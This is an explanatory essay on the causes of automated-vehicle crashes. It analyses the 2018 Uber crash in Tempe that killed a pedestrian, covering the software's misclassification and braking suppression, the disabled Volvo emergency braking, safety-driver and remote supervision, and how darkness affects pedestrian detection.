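# Missed pedestrians at night or failed supervision: what causes automated-vehicle crashes

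## What would it mean for perception, or for supervision, to be the cause?

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a main road away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber's safety driver, who was employed to watch the road, was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

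This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

One explanation of the death is that the software caused the crash, because it was driving, had more than five seconds to notice a person on an open road, and did not brake. On this view, it makes no difference that the driver was a computer, or that somebody else might have grabbed the wheel. Many news readers saw the crash explained this way. When investigators released their documents in November 2019, KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster in San Diego, opened its report with the car's failure to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian, and Streetsblog California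 (2019) put Uber's software flaws in its headline.

The rival explanation starts from the car being a prototype. Its makers expected the software to make mistakes, so they put a person in the driver's seat. On this view, the mistake was ordinary for a test programme and led to a death because nothing caught it. The article under that same Streetsblog headline contains some of the evidence: Uber's Arizona team had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff, and five months before the crash it had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) also reported on the software, the distracted driver and the missing safety division together.

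Both explanations are reasonable, and they rely on nearly all the same facts. Their differences are easier to see with an understanding of what the driving software does between detecting something and braking for it, and who or what is supposed to step in when the software gets that wrong.

### From sensor to brake

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, within set conditions. Uber's system worked only on routes the company had mapped. Such a system works in stages, each relying on the one before, so an early error affects every later stage.

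Perception covers the steps from sensing an object to tracking its movement. Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, had a lidar on its roof, which measured distance by timing reflected laser pulses and had a range of over 100 metres. Eight radars measured distance with radio waves, out to 180 metres in a narrow beam, and eleven cameras covered the full circle around the car. The software uses these signals to detect objects, which means determining that something is there and where it is. It then classifies each object with a label. Uber's software had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and a fourth, "other", for anything it could not identify. The software also tracks each object over time to calculate its speed and heading.

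Next, in path prediction, the software estimates where the object will go. The planning stage compares that estimate with the car's intended path and, if the two cross, changes the car's speed or steering. The change is usually gentle, but in an emergency the car has to brake hard.

When people say a car "didn't see" somebody, the car may have failed at any of these steps, and even the NTSB counts path prediction as part of perception in one passage. The distinction matters because a car can still hit a person its sensors have located accurately.

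Suppose a man is pushing a loaded shopping trolley across a wide road, from left to right, far from any crosswalk. An automated car is approaching in the right-hand lane at 45 mph, which is 20 metres a second. Its lidar picks him up at 100 metres, while he is still one lane over, so there are five seconds left. From then on the car measures his position correctly all the time. What it does about him depends on the label, and the rules in Uber's 2018 software, as the NTSB describes them, would have worked out like this:

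| Label | What the software assumed | Where it expected the man to go |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, without interruption | No set goal outside a crosswalk, but his observed speed counted | Possibly across, into the car's lane |
| Vehicle or bicycle | An object in a lane generally follows that lane | Along the next lane, beside the car |
| Other | No goal at all | Nowhere |

Only the top row gives the car a reason to slow down early. A change of label made things worse, because the software then discarded the object's earlier positions and predicted its path from scratch. A man with a trolley has an odd outline, so his label may well change repeatedly. Each time it does, the software stops taking into account his steady progress towards the car's lane. If the label keeps changing, or settles on the wrong thing, he may not count as an obstacle until he is in the car's way.

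Something close to this happened in Tempe, where the label changed several times. So "the software failed to recognise her" can mean that it mislabelled her, lost her tracking history, or lacked an assumption about how people behave. The missing assumption was not a malfunction, because the software ran as Uber's engineers had written it, and they had not provided for pedestrians who cross mid-block.

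A correct prediction can prevent a crash only if the car acts on it. Uber's software delayed braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, partly to give the person at the wheel time to take over. Because of this design, the software's behaviour is hard to assess without also considering how it was supervised.

### Who is supposed to catch the error

The usual scale for classifying automated cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), and the boundary that matters here is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a human drives, with help, and must watch the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, although at Level 3 a person must still be ready to take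 over when prompted.

A test car with a safety driver is hard to place on this scale. The NTSB put the intent of Uber's system at Level 4, meaning that the finished product would need nobody to watch the road, but the test version did need somebody. Uber required its safety drivers (the NTSB calls them "vehicle operators") to monitor both the road and the software, to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take control in an emergency. They also had to log unusual events on a tablet. A trained employee has the job of catching errors, and her employer writes the rules, sets the shifts and can check a camera to see whether she is doing it.

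According to SAE International, the automated driving system itself is responsible for avoiding crashes at Levels 3 to 5. Uber's prototype could brake for hazards, but in the worst emergencies its design left crash avoidance largely to the safety driver, which made her the main safeguard in those situations rather than a backup.

In a customer's car with driver assistance, the software steers and controls the speed while the owner remains the driver. In Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's copy of the SAE role table, the Level 2 driver supervises the system and steps in as necessary. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver is by definition responsible for catching the error. But this driver is a member of the public who bought the system as a convenience and has not had Uber's three weeks of training, and no supervisor reviews the video. The NTSB mentions Tesla's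 Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist as names that can add to public confusion about how much these cars do by themselves.

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel, and usually nobody is watching it from a control room either, though people often imagine otherwise. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the industry, questioned seven companies about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that these workers generally do not steer, brake or accelerate. They offer guidance when the car cannot proceed or its software cannot reliably determine how to. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of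 remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

The staffing figures support the same conclusion. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not every car is on the road at once, so there are fewer than 43 active cars per assistant, but still far more than one.

More importantly, remote assistance mostly begins with a request from the car, which requires the software to detect that it has a problem. If the software has confidently labelled the man with the trolley as a stationary object, it detects no problem and does not request help. Signal delay also leaves the remote worker less time to respond. Waymo told Markey's office that its one-way delay was 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 to staff overseas. A car at 45 mph travels three to five metres in that time, before the worker has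 assessed the picture or sent an answer. Remote assistance can help a car that is stuck, but it is close to useless when the car has missed a pedestrian two seconds ahead.

Supervision can also introduce errors. The companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office counters with an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, and its software failed to catch the mistake.

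### What the supervision system consists of

The supervision system, in the wider sense, is everything meant to catch the driving software's errors, including the person watching.

Another part is the independent technical safeguard. The Volvo that Uber modified came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and brake without driver input when a collision was imminent. Uber had it switch off whenever the automated driving system was engaged. Both companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. A backup with its own sensors and software may catch what the main system misses, because it doesn't repeat the mistakes in that system's labels.

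The company decides how many people sit in the car, whether anyone reviews the camera footage, and which risks are acceptable on a public road. The regulator decides who may test and on what conditions. Neither can act in the last five seconds before a crash, but their decisions months or years earlier determine what is in place by then.

In 2018, US regulators did little to oversee automated-vehicle testing, partly because of how they divide responsibility. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) traditionally oversees vehicles, and the states oversee drivers. A test car in which software and a human share control fits neither category. NHTSA asked developers for safety self-assessments but did not require them. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California. Arizona required no application as long as someone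 was sitting in the car.

Human decisions and machine behaviour contributed to both the perception and the supervision failures in Tempe, so "was it the technology or the human?" is the wrong way to divide the causes. Volvo's emergency braking is technology, and it serves as a second perception system. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that in hindsight the Volvo system was better able to detect a pedestrian that night, a judgement that relies on simulations and track tests from after the crash. If he is right, one of the supervision failures was that a company had turned off the better pedestrian detector. The driving software, in turn, had a gap because the people who developed it had not planned for jaywalkers.

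It is more useful to distinguish between whatever drives the car and whatever checks the driving. SAE International's definitions roughly follow this division. The 2016 edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions* does not count active safety systems as driving automation, because they act only for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. The division is imperfect. Uber's one-second hold on braking was part of the driving software, but it made sense only on the assumption that a supervisor was paying attention. It therefore belongs to both explanations, and assigning it to only one would prejudge the answer.

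### Four questions in one word

Much of the disagreement over Tempe comes from the word "cause", which people use for four different inquiries.

One question is what physically happened. Investigators can answer most of it from the car's logs and cameras, which record the labels the software assigned, the car's speed, and where the operator was looking. The perception and supervision explanations hardly differ on this question.

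A cause can also be a factor without which the harm would not have occurred, which lawyers call a but-for cause. A single event can have many of them. Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune reported. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Both statements can be true, so showing that either better perception or better supervision would have saved Herzberg does not rule out the other failure as a cause.

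Blame is a separate matter from cause because it depends on duties and on what people knew. A factor can make a difference without being anyone's fault. The median in Tempe had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath to the spot where Herzberg crossed, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash. If the rocks had been there in 2018, she might have used the crosswalk, but few people would blame the paving for the crash. Under its own rules, the NTSB does not assign fault, and federal statute keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

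The remaining question is what should be changed, and its answer may differ from the answers to the others. In its formal statement of probable cause, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road. It then issued six recommendations: two to NHTSA, two to the state of Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and one to Uber, which it told to finish building a safety management system. The NTSB addressed none of them to safety drivers and did not ask for better recognition of pedestrians, though Uber had already rewritten that part of its software by then.

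## What did the Tempe car detect, and why did it not brake?

Nearly everything known about the software's behaviour that night comes from its own logs. Uber gave investigators a summary of the data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded, which they used to build a timeline. The group behind the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document that preceded the final report, consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a director from Volvo. Volvo's factory-fitted recorders also captured the car's speed and movements, and their data matched Uber's. The labels and predicted paths come only from Uber's data, but they reflect poorly on the company, which is some reason to trust them.

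According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, the sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and the software recognised an emergency at 1.3 seconds. The final report revised these figures to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds, so press coverage from 2018 uses slightly different numbers.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes. To reach its lane she had to cross a widening strip where two left-turn lanes began, and then the whole of the left through lane. This is the NTSB's record of the approach, cut down to the essentials:

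| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
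| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The radar detected Herzberg first, when she was about 10 feet out from the median and the car was 350 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle and estimated her speed. Four tenths of a second later the lidar also detected her, but the software treated this detection as a new object, with no history and no known speed.

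The system then began to change its labels. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, told the board's public meeting that it had "waffled" (Transport Topics, 2019). Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software predicted crossed the car's path, so it did not slow the car.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software had gone back to classifying her as "other". This time it responded by planning to steer around her on the right. Because it treated her as stationary, the planned path led towards the side she was walking to. Three tenths of a second later she had moved far enough to make the manoeuvre impossible, and the software registered an emergency.

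The speeds in the table fall because the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. The software had planned this gradual slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact. It made a separate plan to slow down for Herzberg only 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a small communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether that plan took effect before the safety driver grabbed the wheel.

### Why the software never predicted her path

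Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its goal and its tracking history. The goal was the usual destination of objects with the same label in that place, and the tracking history was the list of positions where the software had already located the object.

Herzberg's earlier movement would have been enough to predict her path, without identifying what kind of object she was. The lane widths and times in the NTSB's report imply that she crossed the left lane at a little under 6 feet per second, a brisk walk. She had just entered that lane 3.9 seconds before impact. If she kept moving at the same pace, she would be near the middle of the car's lane when the car arrived.

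The software couldn't do this because each change of label discarded the earlier positions. Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, a study of how to model responsibility for AI-based systems, trace the missing collision warning to the same loss of information. The table shows that at 4.2 seconds before impact, the software relabelled the object as a vehicle with no position history and treated it as stationary. By 3.9 seconds, Herzberg had moved less than 2 feet under the new label, which gave little evidence of sideways movement. The software gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of following that lane, so it predicted that the object would travel beside the car. Over the next second or so, the label switched back and forth, and each switch erased the history again. Switching to "other" also removed the goal.

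The lost history doesn't explain everything, however. The NTSB's table, which lists only changes, shows no change of label between 2.6 and 1.5 seconds before impact. The software therefore labelled Herzberg a bicycle for that whole 1.1 seconds and, by the NTSB's description of the rules, should have been accumulating her positions. She walked about 6 feet sideways in that time, yet the predicted path still ran straight along the left lane. The NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on more factors than the table lists, so this is not proof, but the assumption that bicycles follow lanes seems to have outweighed the evidence that she was crossing. If so, the prediction would have been little better even if the software had kept the same wrong label throughout.

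When the software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it still had not predicted that Herzberg would walk across the road. It had changed her label to "bicycle" once more, again with no history, and given the bicycle a goal in the lane where it now was, which happened to be the car's own lane. The software detected a conflict because she was already in front of the car.

If the software had kept labelling her a pedestrian, it could still have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross. Fortune's report of November 2019 quoted the NTSB's statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but this did not mean that the software was unable to recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

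The NTSB's final report is inconsistent about why the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to one passage, it was because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. According to a later one, the software could identify pedestrians but lacked a jaywalking goal for them, and the wrong labels came from the general difficulty of identifying objects. The later account is more plausible, because Uber's rule for predicting a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's speed would have been useless if the software could never label someone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

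The NTSB does not say which features of a person pushing a bicycle made the software mislabel her as a vehicle. Its table lists either radar or lidar as the source of every label, and neither sensor needs daylight.

### What the software did in an emergency

The software correctly determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Its response followed rules that Uber had chosen.

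Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than the software was allowed to use. It limited the software to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Tempe police calculated that the car itself could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road. Uber also limited jerk, the rate of change in deceleration that people in a car feel as a jolt, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³).

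The software's jerk limit let deceleration rise by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the software's maximum of 7 m/s². It had 1.2 seconds left before it hit Herzberg, so it could not have reached that maximum even if the software had started braking immediately.

It did not start immediately, because of action suppression. As the NTSB describes the procedure, it worked like this:

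1. The software withheld braking for one second. In that time it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated an alternative path, and the safety driver could take control.
2. If the hazard had disappeared or proved false, the software abandoned the emergency manoeuvre.
3. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked, up to those limits.
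4. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

The car travelled about 60 feet during the one second in which its software suppressed braking. It was roughly 12 feet from Herzberg when the alert sounded. The safety driver had looked up from her phone by then, but she braked only after the impact.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* places the alert earlier, when suppression began, and says the software handed over control then. But the NTSB's final report states that the operator got no alert at that point. So the software was suppressing braking partly to let the operator take over, without giving her any signal that she needed to.

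Under these rules, the car could brake quite firmly for a hazard it predicted early but would usually brake only slightly for one it predicted late. By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the software could use, and after a second of delay the car would normally need to brake harder still. The third step could therefore apply only if the situation had improved in the meantime, for instance because the object had moved or the software had found an easier path. If the danger remained, the usual outcome would be a late alert and a gentle slowdown.

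The last step is the hardest to defend, because a slower impact is easier to survive. Dr. Humphreys estimated in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 seconds. This estimate assumes strong braking from the first instant, which Uber's jerk limit did not permit.

Uber used suppression because the software sometimes raised false alarms, and the company did not want the car to make extreme manoeuvres in response. A car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. In 25 of 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, another vehicle ran into the back of an Uber test car. The NTSB does not link these collisions to false alarms, so they show only that following drivers were often too close or too slow to stop.

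The NTSB partly accepted Uber's reasoning. It thought that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect errors. It objected mainly to combining this with the fourth step. If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, a false alarm was less likely, but the software still would not brake hard unless it could avoid the collision altogether.

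After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. It also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts the time needed to reach 7 m/s² to about a third of a second, and let the car brake hard even when that would only soften an impact. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the March 2018 software could have done without suppression at 45 mph, because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and had changed other parts of the software as well.

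Before any of these rules were public, Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash*, relayed a report that Uber suspected a problem in the software that decides whether to avoid an object. This explanation fits the final 1.2 seconds reasonably well but the preceding four seconds less well, because for most of that time the software had not predicted anything it needed to avoid.

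### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The car had a second set of software that could apply the brakes, a Volvo package marketed as City Safety. It included forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an imminent crash, and automatic emergency braking. The package could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. For pedestrians and cyclists, it worked at speeds up to 43 mph, close to the car's speed in the last two seconds before the crash.

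City Safety was active whenever a person drove the car and switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took over. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to set this up.

Both companies blamed the shared radar frequencies and a brake module that could not rank competing commands. A radar measures distance by timing the return of its own signal, and the companies thought it highly likely that the two sets of radars would misinterpret each other's signals.

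Uber had overcome both obstacles by the time it returned to public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's command should take priority in which circumstances. Volvo's warning and braking then stayed on during automated driving. The incompatibility therefore explains why the systems could not run together in March 2018, but not why Uber was testing at 45 mph before anyone had solved the problem.

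The NTSB criticized Uber for removing Volvo's system without replacing everything it did. Uber's software could also brake for hazards, but it used less than the car's full braking force and, unlike Volvo's system, did not brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash.

Many accounts confuse Uber's suppressed braking with Volvo's disabled braking. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking to reduce "erratic" behaviour. In the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber gave that reason for withholding emergency braking in its own self-driving system. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab wrote that Volvo's system had determined, 1.3 seconds before impact, that the car needed to brake, but that system was off. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety and security, lists disabled emergency braking among the failures in Tempe without specifying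 whether it was Uber's or Volvo's.

Suppression was a rule inside the driving software that took effect only after the software had recognised an emergency. Volvo's system did not depend on that recognition, so by switching it off Uber gave up a chance to catch the error several steps earlier.

### Which steps failed

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing for Autonomous Driving*, use the Tempe crash to illustrate how hard it is to assign a software failure to one component. They argue that the car's records rule out a missed detection, and also an error in the controls, because the car followed the path the software had planned. But the records alone don't show whether the bad predictions came from a fault in the prediction software or from the wrong labels it received. The planning software may also have been unprepared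 for jaywalkers.

One way to find the cause of a crash is to rerun it in simulation with one component replaced by an idealised version that always gives the right output. If the crash no longer happens, that component is the likely cause. In a benchmark of real bugs from open-source driving software, a tool using this method identified the faulty component every time. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB's description of Uber's rules explains much of the cause without a simulation.

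The software detected an object at 350 feet and tracked something at Herzberg's position until the impact, although it repeatedly treated her as a new object. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before. But the system did not count a wrong label as a fault, so the lack of reported failures does not show that it identified her correctly. A sensor error or a problem with data recording could make the system disengage suddenly and sound an alert, but a label that changed several times in about a second did not trigger either response.

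The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly from the first detection to the last. Classification is the step where the software most clearly produced a result its engineers did not want.

Prediction also failed, but here the software largely did what it was programmed to do. It had no goal for jaywalkers, although Uber had reason to foresee the need for one. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and several drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road.

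Errors in classification and prediction took up the first 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds. By the last 1.2 seconds the software had recognised the danger, but the car did not brake because Uber had deliberately left braking in that situation to the safety driver. More accurate classification would not have changed what the system's rules allowed it to do in that time.

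## Does darkness explain why pedestrians are missed?

Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark, almost all of them with a human driving. Darkness is therefore an obvious possible cause of the Tempe crash, in which the car hit Herzberg at 9:58 p.m.

But some roads are much darker at night than others. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022) cites NHTSA figures for 2015 to 2019, in which 34% of pedestrian deaths occurred at night on unlit roads. About 65% of those deaths were in urban areas. Subtracting the 34% from the share of all pedestrian deaths that occur at night suggests that around four in ten pedestrian deaths happen in the dark on lit roads, as Herzberg's did. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different years and may count dawn and dusk differently.

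We can't tell from these shares how much of the danger comes from the lack of light. Fewer people walk at night, so the risk per walk must be higher than in daytime, but drivers and pedestrians are also more likely to be tired or drunk, and emptier roads allow higher speeds. To separate the effect of darkness from these other factors, it helps to know how it affects each kind of sensor and then to compare how cars brake in different light.

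### What each sensor loses in the dark

Ordinary cameras and eyes need an outside source of light, while lidar and radar send out their own signals. Thermal cameras detect the heat objects give off.

| Sensor | What it receives | Effect of darkness | Effect of fog or dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light from the sun, street lamps or headlights | Weaker signal, more noise | Scattered light washes out the picture |
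| Human eye | The same visible light | Less contrast and detail | Much the same as for a camera |
| Lidar | Reflections of its own laser pulses | None, or a slight gain | Shorter range, false reflections |
| Radar | Reflections of its own radio waves | None | Little |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | Usually none, often a gain | Shorter range in thick fog |

A camera pixel counts photons (particles of light), and the count varies randomly by roughly its square root. Suppose that under headlights at 30 metres, a pixel collects 100 photons from the road surface and 50 from a dark coat. The difference of 50 stands out against random variation of about 12. The light from a headlight weakens with the square of the distance, so at 120 metres the same pixel would collect about 6 photons from the road and 3 from the coat. The difference would then be about 3, roughly the same size as the random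 variation.

Software can combine neighbouring pixels to reduce this noise, but at four times the distance the person also covers only a sixteenth as many pixels. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs the image. In a thirtieth of a second, somebody walking at Herzberg's pace moves about 6 centimetres, and the car's own movement adds more blur.

The eye has a similar problem, since its sensitivity to contrast falls in dim light. Whether a human driver on an unlit road can stop in time depends heavily on how far the headlights reach. Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, which limits their range. A driver at 45 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes as hard as Tempe police calculated the Uber car could, needs about 53 metres to stop. If the headlights reveal a pedestrian at 50 metres, the car hits him at about 15 mph. If they reveal him at 40 metres,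 it hits him at about 34 mph, so losing 10 metres of visibility can greatly reduce his chance of survival.

Clothing matters because drivers see pedestrians by their contrast with the background, and a dark coat contrasts very little with dark asphalt. White fabric reflects more light but scatters it in all directions, whereas retroreflective material, such as that on road workers' vests, sends light back towards its source, so it looks very bright to a driver sitting just above the headlights. Light from oncoming headlights scatters inside the driver's eye and reduces the contrast of anything beside the headlights. In a camera, this glare can saturate part of the image.

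Lidar does not need this light, and it may perform slightly better at night because sunlight adds noise. Fabric that absorbs the laser's infrared light shortens the range at which lidar can detect the wearer, but a coat that looks black doesn't necessarily absorb infrared. Radar does not depend on light either, but it has trouble with pedestrians for other reasons. A person reflects radio waves much more weakly than a car does. Many radars also pick out moving objects by the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the sensor, and somebody walking straight across the road causes hardly any.

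A thermal camera works best when a person is much warmer than the surroundings. It was 56°F (13°C) in Tempe that night, which would have given good contrast. On a summer night in Arizona, when the pavement may be close to body temperature, the contrast would be much poorer. The NTSB's list of sensors on Uber's car does not include a thermal camera.

Fog, dust and sun glare affect sensors differently from darkness. Darkness leaves the air between the car and the pedestrian clear, so lidar can make up for what a camera loses. Fog and dust scatter both visible light and laser light, so they can degrade both sensors, and brighter headlights may only light up the fog. Low sun gives a camera too much light. The federal investigation of Tesla crashes in reduced visibility concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, so it isn't direct evidence about darkness. In Tempe, the air was clear enough to rule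 these conditions out. The road was dry, and the weather station at the nearby airport recorded no rain.

### How well pedestrian braking works at night

The best field evidence on darkness comes from ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a study of police-reported crashes. Cars with pedestrian-detecting brakes had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without them across all light conditions combined, but there was no difference on unlit roads at night.

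*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* covered models on which the braking system was optional, so it could compare cars of the same model with and without it. One method compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year, but insurance records don't include how often an owner drives past pedestrians, or how often they do so after dark.

The other method avoids this problem by measuring exposure to traffic with crashes that the braking system cannot affect. In a hypothetical example, equipped cars have 73 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 of these unrelated crashes and unequipped cars have 100, so the system appears to cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 27%. The two methods gave similar results, with reductions of 25% to 27% in pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% in crashes that injured a pedestrian.

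The breakdown by lighting is the most useful part for understanding the Tempe crash. Streetsblog USA reported that the system reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by about 32% in daylight and 33% on well-lit roads after dark. These similar reductions suggest that the amount of light on the pedestrian matters much more than the time of day.

This comparison may reflect differences other than light. Unlit roads may also differ from lit ones in speed and traffic, and buyers who pay for an optional safety system may drive more cautiously or get better headlights in the same package. Failing to find a benefit on unlit roads also doesn't prove that there is none, particularly once researchers divide the crashes into smaller groups.

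A track test can hold more of these things constant. *Automatic Emergency Braking With Pedestrian Detection Tested* describes an IIHS test of eight small SUVs from model years 2019 to 2022. The cars used one camera, two cameras, a camera with radar, or radar alone. IIHS tested each car once with high beams and once with low beams, so any change in its performance could be attributed to the headlights. The article's figure of a third for the share of pedestrian deaths that happen at night appears to cover only unlit roads, and the true share is more than twice as large.

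In March 2022 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), asked NHTSA to require pedestrian braking that works in all light conditions. Their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) was based on the same gap between lit and unlit roads.

IIHS then looked more closely at clothing and street lighting. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) toward an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. They varied the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes, which included a plain black outfit and a black outfit with retroreflective material.

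Safety clothing like the reflective outfit helps human drivers see pedestrians, but IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* warned that it may make people harder for these systems to recognise. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that "some automakers" needed to adjust their systems, so he evidently did not see this as an unavoidable limit of the technology.

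The experiment used only three models and one speed, so it can't establish how common the problem is, but it does show that more light alone doesn't ensure detection. A reflective strip returns plenty of light to the camera, and a person can easily see it. A likely explanation is that bright bands on an otherwise black figure don't look much like the pedestrians in the images used to develop the software. If so, the software failed to recognize the figure even though the camera received enough light.

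### What a missed person in a benchmark means

Much of the research on detecting pedestrians in low light tests software on images, without using a car. People have already marked every pedestrian in the images, and the miss rate is the share of those pedestrians that the software fails to find at a chosen level of false alarms. The level matters because software can nearly always find more pedestrians if it is allowed more false alarms.

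A car with a 20% miss rate could still notice more than four in five pedestrians, because it receives many images each second and the software may detect a person in one image after missing them in the last. Successive misses are not independent, however, since a black coat in front of a dark hedge is nearly as hard to see a tenth of a second later. The chance of missing someone ten times in a row would therefore be far higher than the one in ten million (0.2^10) expected if the misses were independent.

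The same reasoning applies to several sensors. A camera that misses 20% of people and a lidar that misses 10% would together miss 2% if their errors were independent. This assumption is more reasonable at night than in fog, because darkness affects the camera but not the lidar. But a child partly hidden behind a parked car is hard for both to detect. Even an accurate detection from one sensor is of little use if the car's software gives priority to a wrong label from the other.

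This also affects how to read comparisons of miss rates by age or skin tone. Children are smaller than adults, so at the same distance they cover fewer pixels in a camera image and reflect less of the lidar and radar signals. A gap between children and adults could therefore persist in a car with several sensors. Darker skin reflects less visible light, which can reduce contrast in a night-time image, but clothing usually covers most of the body. Lidar works in the near infrared, where skin tones differ much less, and radar does not detect skin tone. A difference by skin tone in a camera benchmark is therefore most worrying for a car that relies on cameras alone, though it is also a reason to test the complete system in other cars.

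Low miss rates can be misleading too. The Tempe car would have scored quite well on a test that measured only whether its sensors detected an object in the road, but it predicted the wrong path for the pedestrian.

### The night test in the US braking standard

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which would for the first time require carmakers to install automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives a year. That November, the agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) rejected most of the industry's objections but corrected an error in the test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction.

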